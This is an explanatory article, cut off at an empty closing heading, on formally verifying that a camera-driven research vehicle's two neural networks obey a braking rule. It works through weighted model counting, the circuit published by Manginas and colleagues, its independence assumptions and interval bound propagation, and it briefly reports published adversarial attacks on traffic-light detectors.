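# Verifying that a camera-driven vehicle brakes for red lights and cars ahead

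## What is the vehicle, and what would a proof about it say?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science in which researchers try to prove mathematically that a neural network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some set. These networks classify images, advise aircraft on when to turn, or do part of a car's driving. Teams have entered their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. The organisers of the latest round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call the subject "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

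A car should brake when the traffic light ahead is red or when another car is in the way. When neural networks make that decision from a camera image, engineers can test them on thousands of recorded images, but they would also like to know how the networks behave on images they did not record. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) used dashcam footage from an autonomous vehicle to build a small system on which to attempt a proof about unrecorded images.

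The system passes a single image to two separate networks. The object detector outputs two probabilities: that the image contains a red traffic light, and that there is a car in front. The action selector outputs probabilities for accelerating and braking, which always add up to 1. Each network receives only the raw image, not the other's output, so nothing in the design forces their outputs to be consistent. The object detector could assign 95% probability to a red light while the action selector assigns 95% to accelerating.

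The braking rule is meant to exclude that combination. The vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either accelerate or brake, but not both. Manginas and colleagues compute the probability that the four outputs satisfy this rule. An image passes their check if that probability stays above 0.5 for every slightly altered version of the image.

This is a research model, far simpler than a production vehicle. It has no steering, no speedometer and no memory of the previous frame, and its "brake" output is a label that isn't connected to a pedal. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic light detection in automated vehicles typically combines camera images with stored maps, GPS, radio messages from roadside equipment and other sensors, and often smooths the result over successive frames. The two-network system has none of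 these additional inputs and no smoothing, and it is small enough to write down completely.

### Images, networks and small changes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. The dashcam images here are 240 pixels high and 320 wide, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the list for one image, written x, has 230,400 numbers.

A network turns the list into shorter and shorter lists until only a few outputs are left. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard description: each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds them up together with a fixed offset, and then applies a simple function to each sum. The usual choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. In symbols, a layer computes

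z_new = ReLU(W · z_old + b),

where the table W holds the weights and the list b holds the offsets. Training sets both, and afterwards they stay fixed.

One such sum might take two pixel values, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. If the first pixel darkens to 0.6 and the second brightens to 1.0, the sum becomes 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the ReLU outputs 0. A large network contains a great many ReLUs, and a change in the image can switch some of them on or off while leaving others as they were, so the network's overall behaviour is hard to predict even though every step is simple arithmetic.

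Both driving networks have six layers. The first four are convolutional, meaning each sum covers only a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. The last two are ordinary layers, and a final function converts the results into probabilities.

A perturbation is a change to the list x. In the version that matters here, an altered image x′ counts as close to x if no single value has moved by more than ε, the perturbation radius:

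|x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every position j from 1 to 230,400.

All the values may change at once, each up or down. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, which a person would have trouble seeing. The set of all x′ that meet the condition is a box centred on x.

With these pieces a property takes a general form. Let f stand for the network, or for several networks side by side. The claim to prove is

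for every x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set A.

For the braking rule, X is the box around one dashcam image, f is the pair of networks with its four probabilities, and A is the set of combinations of those probabilities that satisfy the rule with a probability above 0.5. Other choices of X and A give quite different claims. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several test problems. One uses a small object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and A contains the outputs in which at least one predicted box still has the right label. Another uses networks that generate collision-avoidance instructions for aircraft, and X is a range of flight situations, each given by five numbers.

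In every case, somebody has to write X in numbers. Proofs about cameras usually start from particular images, mainly because nobody has a formula for "all photographs of a red light", while a box around a given photograph is easy to write down.

### Testing and proof

Testing means running the network on a finite number of images and checking its outputs, so it cannot cover every image in the box around even a single dashcam image. If ε is one brightness step and only whole steps count, each of the 230,400 values can stay the same, go up by one or go down by one. That gives about 3^230,400 images, a number with roughly 110,000 digits. If values may also lie between steps, as the mathematics assumes, there are infinitely many images.

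Testers can do better than trying random images by using an adversarial attack, in which a program looks for the changes to an image that push the network hardest towards a wrong answer. If the attack succeeds, the altered image disproves the property, but the property may still be false if the attack fails. *SoundnessBench* (2024), for example, includes networks trained to be wrong at 206 inputs picked in advance and right nearly everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would fail.

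A verifier is software that reasons about all of X at once. It takes the network, X and A, and either proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or leaves it undecided. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which the "network" is f(x) = x, X is all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 refutes this claim. The weaker claim that the output is at least 0.9 is true, and a verifier that computes the exact output bounds, 0.9 to 1.1, proves it. A cruder verifier might establish only that the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Those bounds are correct but too loose to settle the weaker claim, so the verifier returns "undecided" even though the claim is true.

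A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. (Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, which Liu and colleagues treat as part of completeness.) Complete verifiers tend to be slow on large networks, so Manginas and colleagues gave up completeness for speed. Their method is sound, so passing proves the property. An image that does not pass may have a real counterexample nearby, or the bounds may have been too loose.

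The competition's scoring shows how the field ranks these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, because they can easily check its supposed counterexample by running the network on it. A proof over infinitely many images has no such quick check, so anyone who relies on one has to trust the verifier's code.

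That code can be wrong. *SoundnessBench* used hidden counterexamples to expose bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which nevertheless won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. So even when a method is sound on paper, the soundness of a program that implements it has to be established separately.

Rounding is a smaller complication. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer running a network rounds at every step, so the two can give different answers very close to the edge of A. For the 2026 round, Ladner and colleagues therefore stopped accepting counterexamples whose input lies slightly outside X. If the input is valid but the output breaks the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a rival tool that reports a proof. They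 call this a compromise, since no such rule can settle the borderline cases for every computer.

### One pixel, and what came after

An early result on traffic lights shows how little a good test score can guarantee. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017; TACAS conference, 2018) examined the network that won the Nexar traffic light challenge, a public contest with more than 18,000 dashcam images. The network classified each image as "red", "green" or "no traffic light" with more than 90% accuracy.

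Their search program did not need access to the network's weights. It picked out visually conspicuous points in the image, changed pixels there, watched the output and followed up the more promising changes. On 1,000 images, it had to alter an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 numbers in an image before the label changed, which took about 0.3 seconds per image. In one photograph, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence. The researchers then tried to change the label to green on the 500 images that the network did not already label green. They succeeded with all 500, changing an average of 3.23 numbers per image, roughly the three colour values of one pixel.

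The network can be more than 90% accurate even though the search succeeded 500 times out of 500, because accuracy was measured on photographs that somebody took, while the search covered images that differ only slightly from them, which no test set contains. Wicker and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, an exhaustive version of their search would prove safety. For images of the size common in research, they estimated that it would have to explore roughly 50,000^100 states.

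The result is limited evidence about the dashcam system. Wicker's search changes a few pixels a lot, moving each changed value to the top or bottom of its range. A proof for a small perturbation radius ε covers small changes to every pixel, so it does not rule out that a large change to one pixel could flip the network's output. Wicker and colleagues call such cases "somewhat artificial", since a real controller would draw on other sensors. The network is also outdated.

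Newer work has moved from single pixels to objects someone could put up in a street. Pavlitska and colleagues printed square patches, placed them directly under traffic lights and tried to make detectors classify red lights as green. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors. In digital tests on four public traffic light datasets, the patches worked against recent detectors. In tests with a real mobile traffic light, a patch 45 centimetres wide stopped working as the camera moved away, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres suppressed detection of the red light regardless of distance.

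A complete vehicle was much harder to fool. On a closed test area in Karlsruhe, the same researchers drove an automated Audi that combined several cameras with a detailed map and information from earlier frames. At junctions with more than one relevant light, a patch under one of them had no effect because the reading of the other light overrode it. The label never flipped under a bright, clear sky. It flipped inconsistently under cloud, and at medium distances the car kept its speed towards a red light. Closer than 7 metres, the software sometimes recovered the correct colour and lost it again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Closer than 2 metres, it recognised red every time, but too late for the car to stop before the line, and the car ended up in the junction.

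So the maps, extra cameras and memory that the two-network system lacks do protect a vehicle, but not completely, at least against an attacker who knows the detector.

### A stable decision, an obeyed rule, a safe vehicle

It is easy to read more into a proof than it contains, because three different claims go by similar names.

One possible proof would show that the decision is stable, meaning that every image within ε of the original leads to the same action. This wouldn't show that the action is right, because an action selector that accelerates whatever the camera shows, even a red light, is stable for any ε.

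A proof could also show that the decision obeys a rule. The braking rule requires braking only when the object detector finds a red light or a car, so the outputs may change as long as they remain consistent with each other. Suppose a slight alteration to the image makes the object detector miss a red light and the action selector switch from braking to accelerating. The rule holds before and after the alteration, even though the decision has changed. Manginas and colleagues call an image "robust" when it passes the check on the rule. Elsewhere in the literature, the word usually means that a classifier's label does not change, so readers can easily mistake one claim for the other.

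Whether the vehicle is safe depends on how it moves over time. In Karlsruhe the software had the right colour over the last two metres, so checking those final frames individually would have found no error, yet the car still stopped in the junction. A proof of safety would have to account for speed, distance and brakes, and also for the closed loop, in which each action moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Kaulen and colleagues include a verifier, CORA, that handles both open-loop questions about a network's outputs for a set of inputs, which are the kind used in the competition, and closed-loop questions, such as whether a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance for a given time. Liu and colleagues leave closed-loop safety out of their survey. The check that Manginas and colleagues built is open-loop, since it covers the four probabilities computed from a single image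 and does not involve a next image.

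## How does the braking rule become a number?

A verifier works on numbers, so the braking rule must first become arithmetic on the four output probabilities. Manginas and colleagues write the rule as a logical formula, then translate the formula into a calculation of the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that the rule holds. For this rule the calculation fits on one line, but it relies on assumptions about how the four outputs relate to each other. One of these assumptions determines whether the paper's worked example passes or fails.

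### The rule in logic

Four statements can each be true or false for an image: there is a red light, there is a car in front, the vehicle brakes, the vehicle accelerates. The rule connects them in two lines:

(red light or car in front) implies brake

accelerate if and only if not brake

"Implies" has its usual meaning in logic, so the first line is false only if the vehicle does not brake when there is a red light or a car in front. Braking on an empty road therefore does not break the rule. The second line requires exactly one of the two actions. Manginas and colleagues call the first line a safety constraint and the second a common-sense one. In the dashcam data, "car in front" means only a car that has stopped in front of the vehicle. Otherwise the rule would require constant braking in moving traffic.

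Four true-or-false statements can combine in 2^4 = 16 ways. Five of these satisfy both lines:

1. red light, car in front, brake
2. red light, no car, brake
3. no red light, car in front, brake
4. no red light, no car, brake
5. no red light, no car, accelerate

Of the other eleven cases, eight break the second line because the vehicle both brakes and accelerates, or does neither. In the remaining three, it accelerates towards a red light, a car, or both.

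This formula concerns a single moment, although traffic rules usually concern a stretch of time. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys how researchers have put driving rules into logic. Many use temporal logics, which have operators for "always" and "eventually". Linear temporal logic can express the rule that if the light is red, the car must at some point stop before the junction. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, and one group has used it to encode the traffic light rules for urban intersections. Checking a temporal formula requires a record of the vehicle's position and actions over time. The two networks take a single image as input and output no positions, so Manginas and colleagues use ordinary logic without time and reduce "must stop before the junction" to "must brake now".

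### Adding up the cases

Logicians call a case that makes a formula true a "model" of the formula. The satisfiability problem asks whether a formula has any models, and model counting finds how many it has. The braking rule has five. KU Leuven's *The Role of Counting in Probabilistic Reasoning* describes how to get from counting to probability. If every case has a probability, the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it is true.

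This sum is the weighted model count. Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, defines it as the sum of the weights of a formula's satisfying assignments, where the weight of each assignment is a product. In the version that Manginas and colleagues use, every statement v has a probability p(v) of being true, and the weighted model count of a formula φ is

WMC(φ) = the sum, over all cases that satisfy φ, of (the product of p(v) for every v that is true in the case) × (the product of 1 − p(v) for every v that is false in the case).

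Their example has these outputs for one image:

red light 0.6, car in front 0.8, accelerate 0.3, brake 0.7.

Case 5 has no red light (1 − 0.6 = 0.4), no car (1 − 0.8 = 0.2), accelerate true (0.3) and brake false (1 − 0.7 = 0.3), so its weight is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0072. Cases 1 to 4 all have brake true (0.7) and accelerate false (1 − 0.3 = 0.7), so each contains the factor 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They differ only in whether there is a red light or a car, and they cover all four combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so their weights add up to 0.49. Applying the formula literally to four separate statements therefore gives a total of 0.49 + 0.0072 = 0.4972.

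### Compiling the rule into a circuit

Five cases are easy to add by hand, but the number of cases can grow quickly. Manginas and colleagues also tested their method on a problem in which a network reads handwritten digits and the logical part adds them up. Two digits can sum to 17 in two ways (8 and 9 in either order), while five digits can do so in 4,335 ways. No known method for weighted model counting is fast on every formula.

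The usual response is knowledge compilation. Before any image arrives, a program does the slow work of converting the formula into a circuit, which it can then use to compute the weighted count quickly for any set of probabilities. Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt (2016) describe this as a common way to solve the counting problem, with a single pass over the circuit for each set of weights. This saves a vehicle a lot of computation, because the rule stays the same while the probabilities change with every image.

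The braking rule is small enough to compile by hand. Start with "brake" and consider both possibilities. If the vehicle brakes, the first line is true whatever is on the road, and the second line requires that it does not accelerate. If it does not brake, the second line requires that it accelerates, and the first line then allows neither a red light nor a car. The rule is therefore equivalent to

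(brake and not accelerate) or (not brake and accelerate and no red light and no car in front).

Manginas and colleagues represent the rule as a sentential decision diagram. The basic statements and their negations are at the bottom, nodes for AND and OR are above them, and the top node stands for the whole rule. To turn the diagram into an arithmetic circuit, they replace every AND with a multiplication, every OR with an addition, and every "not x" with 1 − x. The probabilities of the basic statements go in at the bottom, and the satisfaction probability comes out at the top.

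These replacements do not work for every formula. "Red light or car in front", converted directly, would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is not a probability, because the addition counts the case with both a red light and a car twice. Addition is correct only where the two sides of an OR cannot both be true. Multiplication is correct only where the two sides of an AND are independent, which the compiler ensures by keeping their variables separate. Rewriting a formula until every node meets these conditions is the expensive part of compilation. The hand-compiled formula above meets them, since its two halves disagree about "brake", and it converts to

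brake × (1 − accelerate) + (1 − brake) × accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car),

where each word now stands for a probability. With the example's numbers this is 0.49 + 0.0072 = 0.4972, the same as before.

The circuit in the paper is shorter. Manginas and colleagues write it as the polynomial

p = (1 − car) × (1 − red) × accelerate + brake.

Multiplying the first three factors gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024, and adding 0.7 for "brake" gives 0.724, the value that Manginas and colleagues print at the top of their circuit. They describe this value as the sum of the probabilities of the same five cases, and say only that they minimised the diagram to keep it concise.

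### Why the same numbers give 0.724 and 0.4972

The two results differ because the literal formula treats the action selector's outputs, "accelerate" and "brake", as independent statements, while the shorter circuit treats them as the two possible outcomes of a single choice. In the second case, "not accelerate" means the same thing as "brake", so its probability should be counted only once in each case.

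| Case | One two-way choice | Four independent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, car, brake | 0.336 | 0.2352 |
| Red light, no car, brake | 0.084 | 0.0588 |
| No red light, car, brake | 0.224 | 0.1568 |
| No red light, no car, brake | 0.056 | 0.0392 |
| No red light, no car, accelerate | 0.024 | 0.0072 |
| Total | 0.724 | 0.4972 |

With two coins, the vehicle both accelerates and brakes with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and does neither with the same probability. Both combinations break the second line of the rule, so the calculation assigns a probability of 0.42 to failures that the action selector cannot produce.

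It cannot produce them because of its last step. The network computes a raw score for each action and passes both scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so its output is a single distribution over the two actions. The object detector ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, so the probabilities of a red light and of a car can both be high or both be low. For this pair of networks, 0.724 is the right value, and 0.4972 would be right only if the action selector had two unconnected outputs.

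The phrase "minimised for conciseness" understates how much the shorter circuit depends on the softmax. If accelerate = 1, brake = 1 and the road is empty, the polynomial returns 2, which is not a valid probability. The polynomial doesn't check the rule's second line, that the vehicle does exactly one thing, because the softmax already guarantees it. That line can never fail in this system, so a proof about the satisfaction probability is in effect a proof about the first line alone.

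This also allows a plainer version of the polynomial. Replace "brake" by 1 − accelerate and collect the terms:

p = 1 − accelerate × [1 − (1 − red) × (1 − car)].

The square bracket is one minus the probability that the road is clear of both, which is the probability of a red light or a car (or both). So

p = 1 − accelerate × P(red or car).

The product on the right is the probability of breaking the rule, which happens when there is something to brake for and the vehicle accelerates. In the example, P(red or car) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, so this probability is 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276, and p is again 0.724.

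### The pass mark

Manginas and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5. Write p(x′) for the satisfaction probability that the networks and the circuit produce from an altered image x′. The property to prove about an original image x is

p(x′) > 0.5 for every x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε.

Under the simpler formula, the probability of accelerating times P(red or car) must stay below 0.5 for every such x′. In the worked example, the product is 0.276. If P(red or car) stayed at 0.92, an altered image would violate the property if it raised the probability of accelerating to about 0.543.

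The two ways of reading the action selector's outputs put the example on opposite sides of the 0.5 threshold. At 0.724 it passes, before considering how far altered images could lower the value, and at 0.4972 it fails even without alteration. The readings also differ in other cases. Suppose the object detector is certain of a red light. If the outputs represent a single two-way choice, p equals the probability of braking, which must exceed 0.5 to pass. If they represent two independent statements, p equals that probability squared, so the probability of braking must exceed about 0.707. On a road that is certainly empty, an action selector split evenly between its two options obeys the rule whichever it takes. The two-way formula gives 1, but the other gives exactly 0.5, which is not enough to pass. Rebuilding the check from the general definition of weighted model counting, with the four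 outputs used as they stand, would therefore produce a much stricter test.

The first version of the paper gives no separate argument for the 0.5 threshold. Above 0.5, the rule is more likely to hold than not, and a two-label classifier usually switches labels at the same point. A stricter developer could require 0.9 or 0.99 without changing the rest of the method, though fewer images would pass.

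### How hard is the exact answer?

The property concerns the lowest value of p over the whole box of altered images. Even with a range for each network output, finding the exact lowest value of a large logical rule within those ranges is difficult, and the paper's account of how difficult has changed between versions.

In a February 2025 preprint, Manginas and colleagues argue that the problem is "NP^#P-hard" for an uncompiled formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may take a very long time. #P is the class of counting problems, such as how many cases satisfy a formula. The superscript means that the program may get answers to counting problems instantly. Here the program searches combinations of high and low values for the network outputs, and testing each combination takes one weighted model count. Compiling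 the rule first does the counting once, at the start, and leaves an NP-hard search for each image. Manas and colleagues, who cite the method in their survey, describe exact verification simply as NP-hard.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) published the paper that September under a title one word longer, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*. It won the best paper award at that year's Conference on Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning, according to a co-author's post, *Best Paper at NeSy 2025* (2025). The published abstract replaces the earlier result with a sharper one, that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is "NP^PP-complete". PP is a close relative of #P whose problems involve deciding whether more than half of all cases satisfy a formula, rather than counting how many do. The two are equally useful for a search of this kind, because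 a program can recover an exact count by solving enough of these threshold problems. The result is sharper because it changes "hard" to "complete", which means that the problem is not only at least as difficult as everything in the class but also belongs to the class, so it is no harder than that.

The braking rule itself is still easy to handle, because there are only four outputs and a computer can quickly try every combination of high and low values. The result matters for bigger rules, and it is why the paper uses only approximate bounds on p.

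### Why not a plain yes or no?

A simpler check would round every output first. It would count a red light as present if the detector gives it more than 0.5, and the vehicle as braking if the action selector gives braking more than 0.5. The rule would then either hold or fail. In the worked example, rounding gives a red light, a car and a braking vehicle, so the rule holds.

Rounding discards doubts that can add up. Take an image for which the detector gives 0.45 for a red light and 0.45 for a car, while the action selector gives 0.8 for accelerating. After rounding, the road is clear and the vehicle may go. But the probability that at least one of the two hazards is there is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.6975, so the satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6975 = 0.442, and the image fails. Failing seems the better verdict for a vehicle that is accelerating towards something that is probably a reason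 to brake. (For other outputs the probability is the more lenient test, and that affects what a pass is worth at a real red light.)

There are other ways to get a graded value from a rule. Manas and colleagues mention training methods based on t-norms, which are functions that extend AND from true and false to the numbers in between. The Gödel t-norm takes the smaller of two values for AND, and its counterpart for OR takes the larger. With these, the two hazards at 0.45 combine to 0.45, so the second doesn't raise the value. If "implies" is read as "not the first, or the second", the first line of the rule gets 0.55, the larger of 0.55 and 0.2, and the same image would pass a mark of 0.5. The survey also covers signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a vehicle keeps or breaks a rule, such as how far its following distance exceeds the minimum. That suits quantities such as distances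 and times, which the two-network system doesn't output.

The braking rule can be verified without probabilities, because the rounded rule is a set of comparisons between outputs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, say that existing tools could already handle logical constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. (Their own proposal is to put a specification network, which recognises what an image contains, inside the property.) Manginas and colleagues wanted a more general method, of which the braking rule is one application. It is meant to verify systems in which a logical part receives probabilities from a network and computes further probabilities from them. In the problem with handwritten digits, for example, the output is a probability for each possible sum. They argue that earlier verification languages had no formal way to express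 such reasoning.

The circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so Manginas and colleagues can attach it to the outputs of the two networks and save everything as one calculation from pixels to p, in a file format that standard verification tools accept.

The satisfaction probability p measures how well the outputs of two networks agree with each other under the rule. It is not an accident rate. A p of 0.724 does not mean that the vehicle would run 27.6% of red lights like this one, because a vehicle that always takes the more probable action would brake here every time. Similarly, a detector output of 0.6 does not guarantee that six in ten such images contain a red light.

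### What the independence assumption costs

The formula for P(red or car) multiplies 1 − red by 1 − car, which is correct only if the two are independent given the image. This means that once the detector has processed the image, any remaining doubt about the light is unrelated to any remaining doubt about the car. Cars stop at red lights, so the two are connected on the road, but the assumption can still hold.

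Sometimes even that is false. Suppose only a red glow is visible through fog. It is either a red traffic light or the tail light of a stopped car, and the detector assigns each a probability of 0.5. The vehicle must brake in either case, so the probability of having to brake is 1, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the action selector assigns a probability of 0.6 to accelerating, the calculated satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55, which passes. The correct value is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4.

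The formula can also overestimate the probability of having to brake. Suppose glare hides a junction that has either both a red light and a car waiting at it, or neither. If each again has a probability of 0.5, the true probability of having to brake is 0.5, but the formula still gives 0.75. An action selector that gives accelerating a probability of 0.7 then fails with a score of 0.475, although the correct score would be 0.65.

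Assuming that the two hazards are independent changes P(red or car) by at most 0.25. However the hazards depend on each other, P(red or car) is at least the larger of their two probabilities and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater). The independent value lies between these limits and is furthest from them when both probabilities are 0.5. If the detector is nearly certain about either hazard, the gap almost vanishes. In the worked example, P(red or car) must be between 0.8 and 1, so p is between 0.70 and 0.76, and the image passes whatever the dependence. For this image, the assumption about "accelerate" and "brake" matters far more than the assumption of independence, since it moved the result from 0.724 to 0.4972.

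The concern is more serious for larger systems. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues argue that treating the extracted symbols as independent limits how well such a system can represent its own uncertainty, and often leads to overconfident predictions and poor results on unfamiliar kinds of data. They replace the assumption with a diffusion model, a network that builds its prediction over several steps, so it can learn which symbols tend to occur together. A much simpler precaution would do for the braking rule. Replacing P(red or car) with its upper limit, the smaller of 1 and red + car, gives a value of p that is never too high, whatever the dependence between the light and the car. The worked example would drop from 0.724 to 0.70 and still pass, while the foggy one would drop from 0.55 to 0.4 and correctly fail.

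## How can every slightly altered image be checked at once?

A verifier can prove that the satisfaction probability p stays above 0.5 throughout the box around a dashcam image by finding any number above 0.5 that p never falls below in that box. This number, called a lower bound, does not have to be the exact minimum of p.

Manginas and colleagues compute such a bound with interval bound propagation. Their program replaces every number in the calculation with a range, starting with the pixels, and works out how each step changes the ranges. One pass from the pixels to p then covers all the images in the box.

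### Ranges instead of numbers

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give a rule for each type of layer. Take a linear layer with weights W and offsets b. If each input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the range has the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. After the layer,

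new centre = W · μ + b

new radius = |W| · r,

where |W| is the table of weights without its minus signs. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move either way. An input that can move by 0.1 and has a weight of −2 can push the sum up or down by 0.2. The new bounds are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius.

A ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so its lower bound is ReLU(l) and its upper bound is ReLU(u). The same reasoning applies to the sigmoid at the end of the object detector and to max pooling, which both driving networks use to keep only the largest number in each small patch. Convolutional layers follow the linear rule because they are linear layers in which most of the weights are zero. In the softmax at the end of the action selector, an action is least probable when its own score is lowest and the other score is highest.

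A toy network with two pixels, x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2, shows the arithmetic:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9)

s = 2·h1 − h2

The vehicle brakes if the braking score s is above 0. For the original image, h1 is 0.6, h2 is 0.1 and s is 1.1.

If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, the two sums inside the ReLUs have centres of 0.6 and 0.1, and both have a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The first lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the second between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and narrow the second to between 0 and 0.3. In the last layer the centre is 2 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.05 and the radius is 2 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.55, so s lies between 0.5 and 1.6 and the vehicle brakes for every image in the box.

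The true range of the score s is 0.7 to 1.5. The score rises with x1 and falls with x2, so it is lowest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3 and highest at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1. The interval bounds are correct but slightly too wide.

The method is cheap. Gowal and colleagues put its cost at about two ordinary runs of the network, however many images the box contains.

### Why the ranges come out too wide

At ε = 0.2, the extra width prevents the verifier from proving a safe case. The same steps put h1 between 0.2 and 1.0 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, so the lower bound on s is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the verifier cannot prove that the vehicle brakes for every image in the box. The vehicle does brake for all of them, because the true minimum of s is 0.3, at the pixel values 0.6 and 0.4.

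The bound of −0.1 combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, but no single image produces both. h1 is lowest when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright, while h2 is highest only when both are bright. The calculation combines them anyway because a range doesn't include the pixel values that produced its ends. For this network, interval bounds prove braking only up to an ε of about 0.18, although braking holds up to 0.275. The error grows in a deeper network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

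Rearranging the calculation can avoid some of this slack. Suppose the toy network also had an accelerating score, t = h1, and the vehicle braked whenever s was larger than t. At ε = 0.1, s is at least 0.5 and t is at most 0.8, so bounding the scores separately shows only that s − t is at least −0.3. Subtracting the formulas first gives s − t = h1 − h2, which is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the vehicle must brake. Gowal and colleagues use this step, merging the last linear layer with the property so that the final subtraction adds no slack. The same step would also work for the action selector, because a softmax over two actions depends only on the difference between their scores.

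### Ranges in the braking rule

The same kind of slack can arise in the braking rule. Manginas and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light and 0.6 to 0.9 for braking as examples of output ranges. Add a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for a car in front. The range for accelerating is 0.1 to 0.4, since the two action probabilities add up to 1. The circuit derived in the previous section computes

p = (1 − car) × (1 − red) × accelerate + brake.

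The lower bound is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.648, and the upper bound is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.152, which is impossible for a probability. The upper bound uses 0.4 for accelerating and 0.9 for braking, although the two probabilities must add up to 1. The lower bound uses 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to only 0.7.

Replacing "brake" with 1 − accelerate before inserting the ranges removes the problem, because each output then appears only once in p = 1 − accelerate × P(red or car). P(red or car) lies between 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, so p lies between 1 − 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.792 and 1 − 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.963. These limits are exact for the given output ranges.

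In this example both lower bounds are above 0.5, so the image passes either way. If the action selector's range for braking were wider, say 0.4 to 0.9, the circuit as published would give a lower bound of 0.448, which fails, while the rearranged form would give 0.688, which passes.

The loss is greatest on an empty road. If the detector is certain that there is no red light and no car, the vehicle cannot break the rule, so p is exactly 1. But plain intervals in the published circuit give a lower bound on p of 1 minus the width of the range for the probability of accelerating. If that probability could vary by 0.5 or more within the box, the image would fail the check even though the vehicle could not break the rule.

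### The worst corner

The exact range of p can be found by checking the corners of the box of output ranges, where every output is at its lower or upper bound. The polynomial never multiplies an output by itself, so if all the outputs but one are held fixed, p changes along a straight line as the remaining one varies, and its lowest and highest values are at the ends. Applying this to each output in turn leads to a corner. With n outputs there are 2^n corners, so the number to check doubles with each output added to the rule.

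For the braking rule, checking one corner is enough. Raising the probability of a red light, a car or accelerating can only lower p, so the worst case has all three at their upper bounds. Other rules don't have this shortcut. For example, the rule "exactly one of A and B is true" has probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which rises with a if b is below 0.5 and falls if b is above 0.5. If both a and b lie between 0.2 and 0.9, the lowest value is 0.18, when both are 0.9, and the highest is 0.74, when one is 0.2 and the other is 0.9. Plain interval arithmetic would give 0.04 to 1.44.

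The number of corners doubles with each network output. In the digit-addition problem, the network gives ten probabilities for each digit, so a sum of five digits can involve 50 outputs and 2^50 corners, about a thousand million million. Searching these corners makes exact checking NP-hard for each image, even after the rule has become a circuit. This means that a method that was fast for every rule would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The number of corners alone doesn't prove this hardness, because some rules, such as the braking rule, allow a method to skip almost all of them.

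All this assumes that the ranges of the network outputs are known. Finding those exactly is a separate problem, and it is NP-hard too.

### Exact solvers

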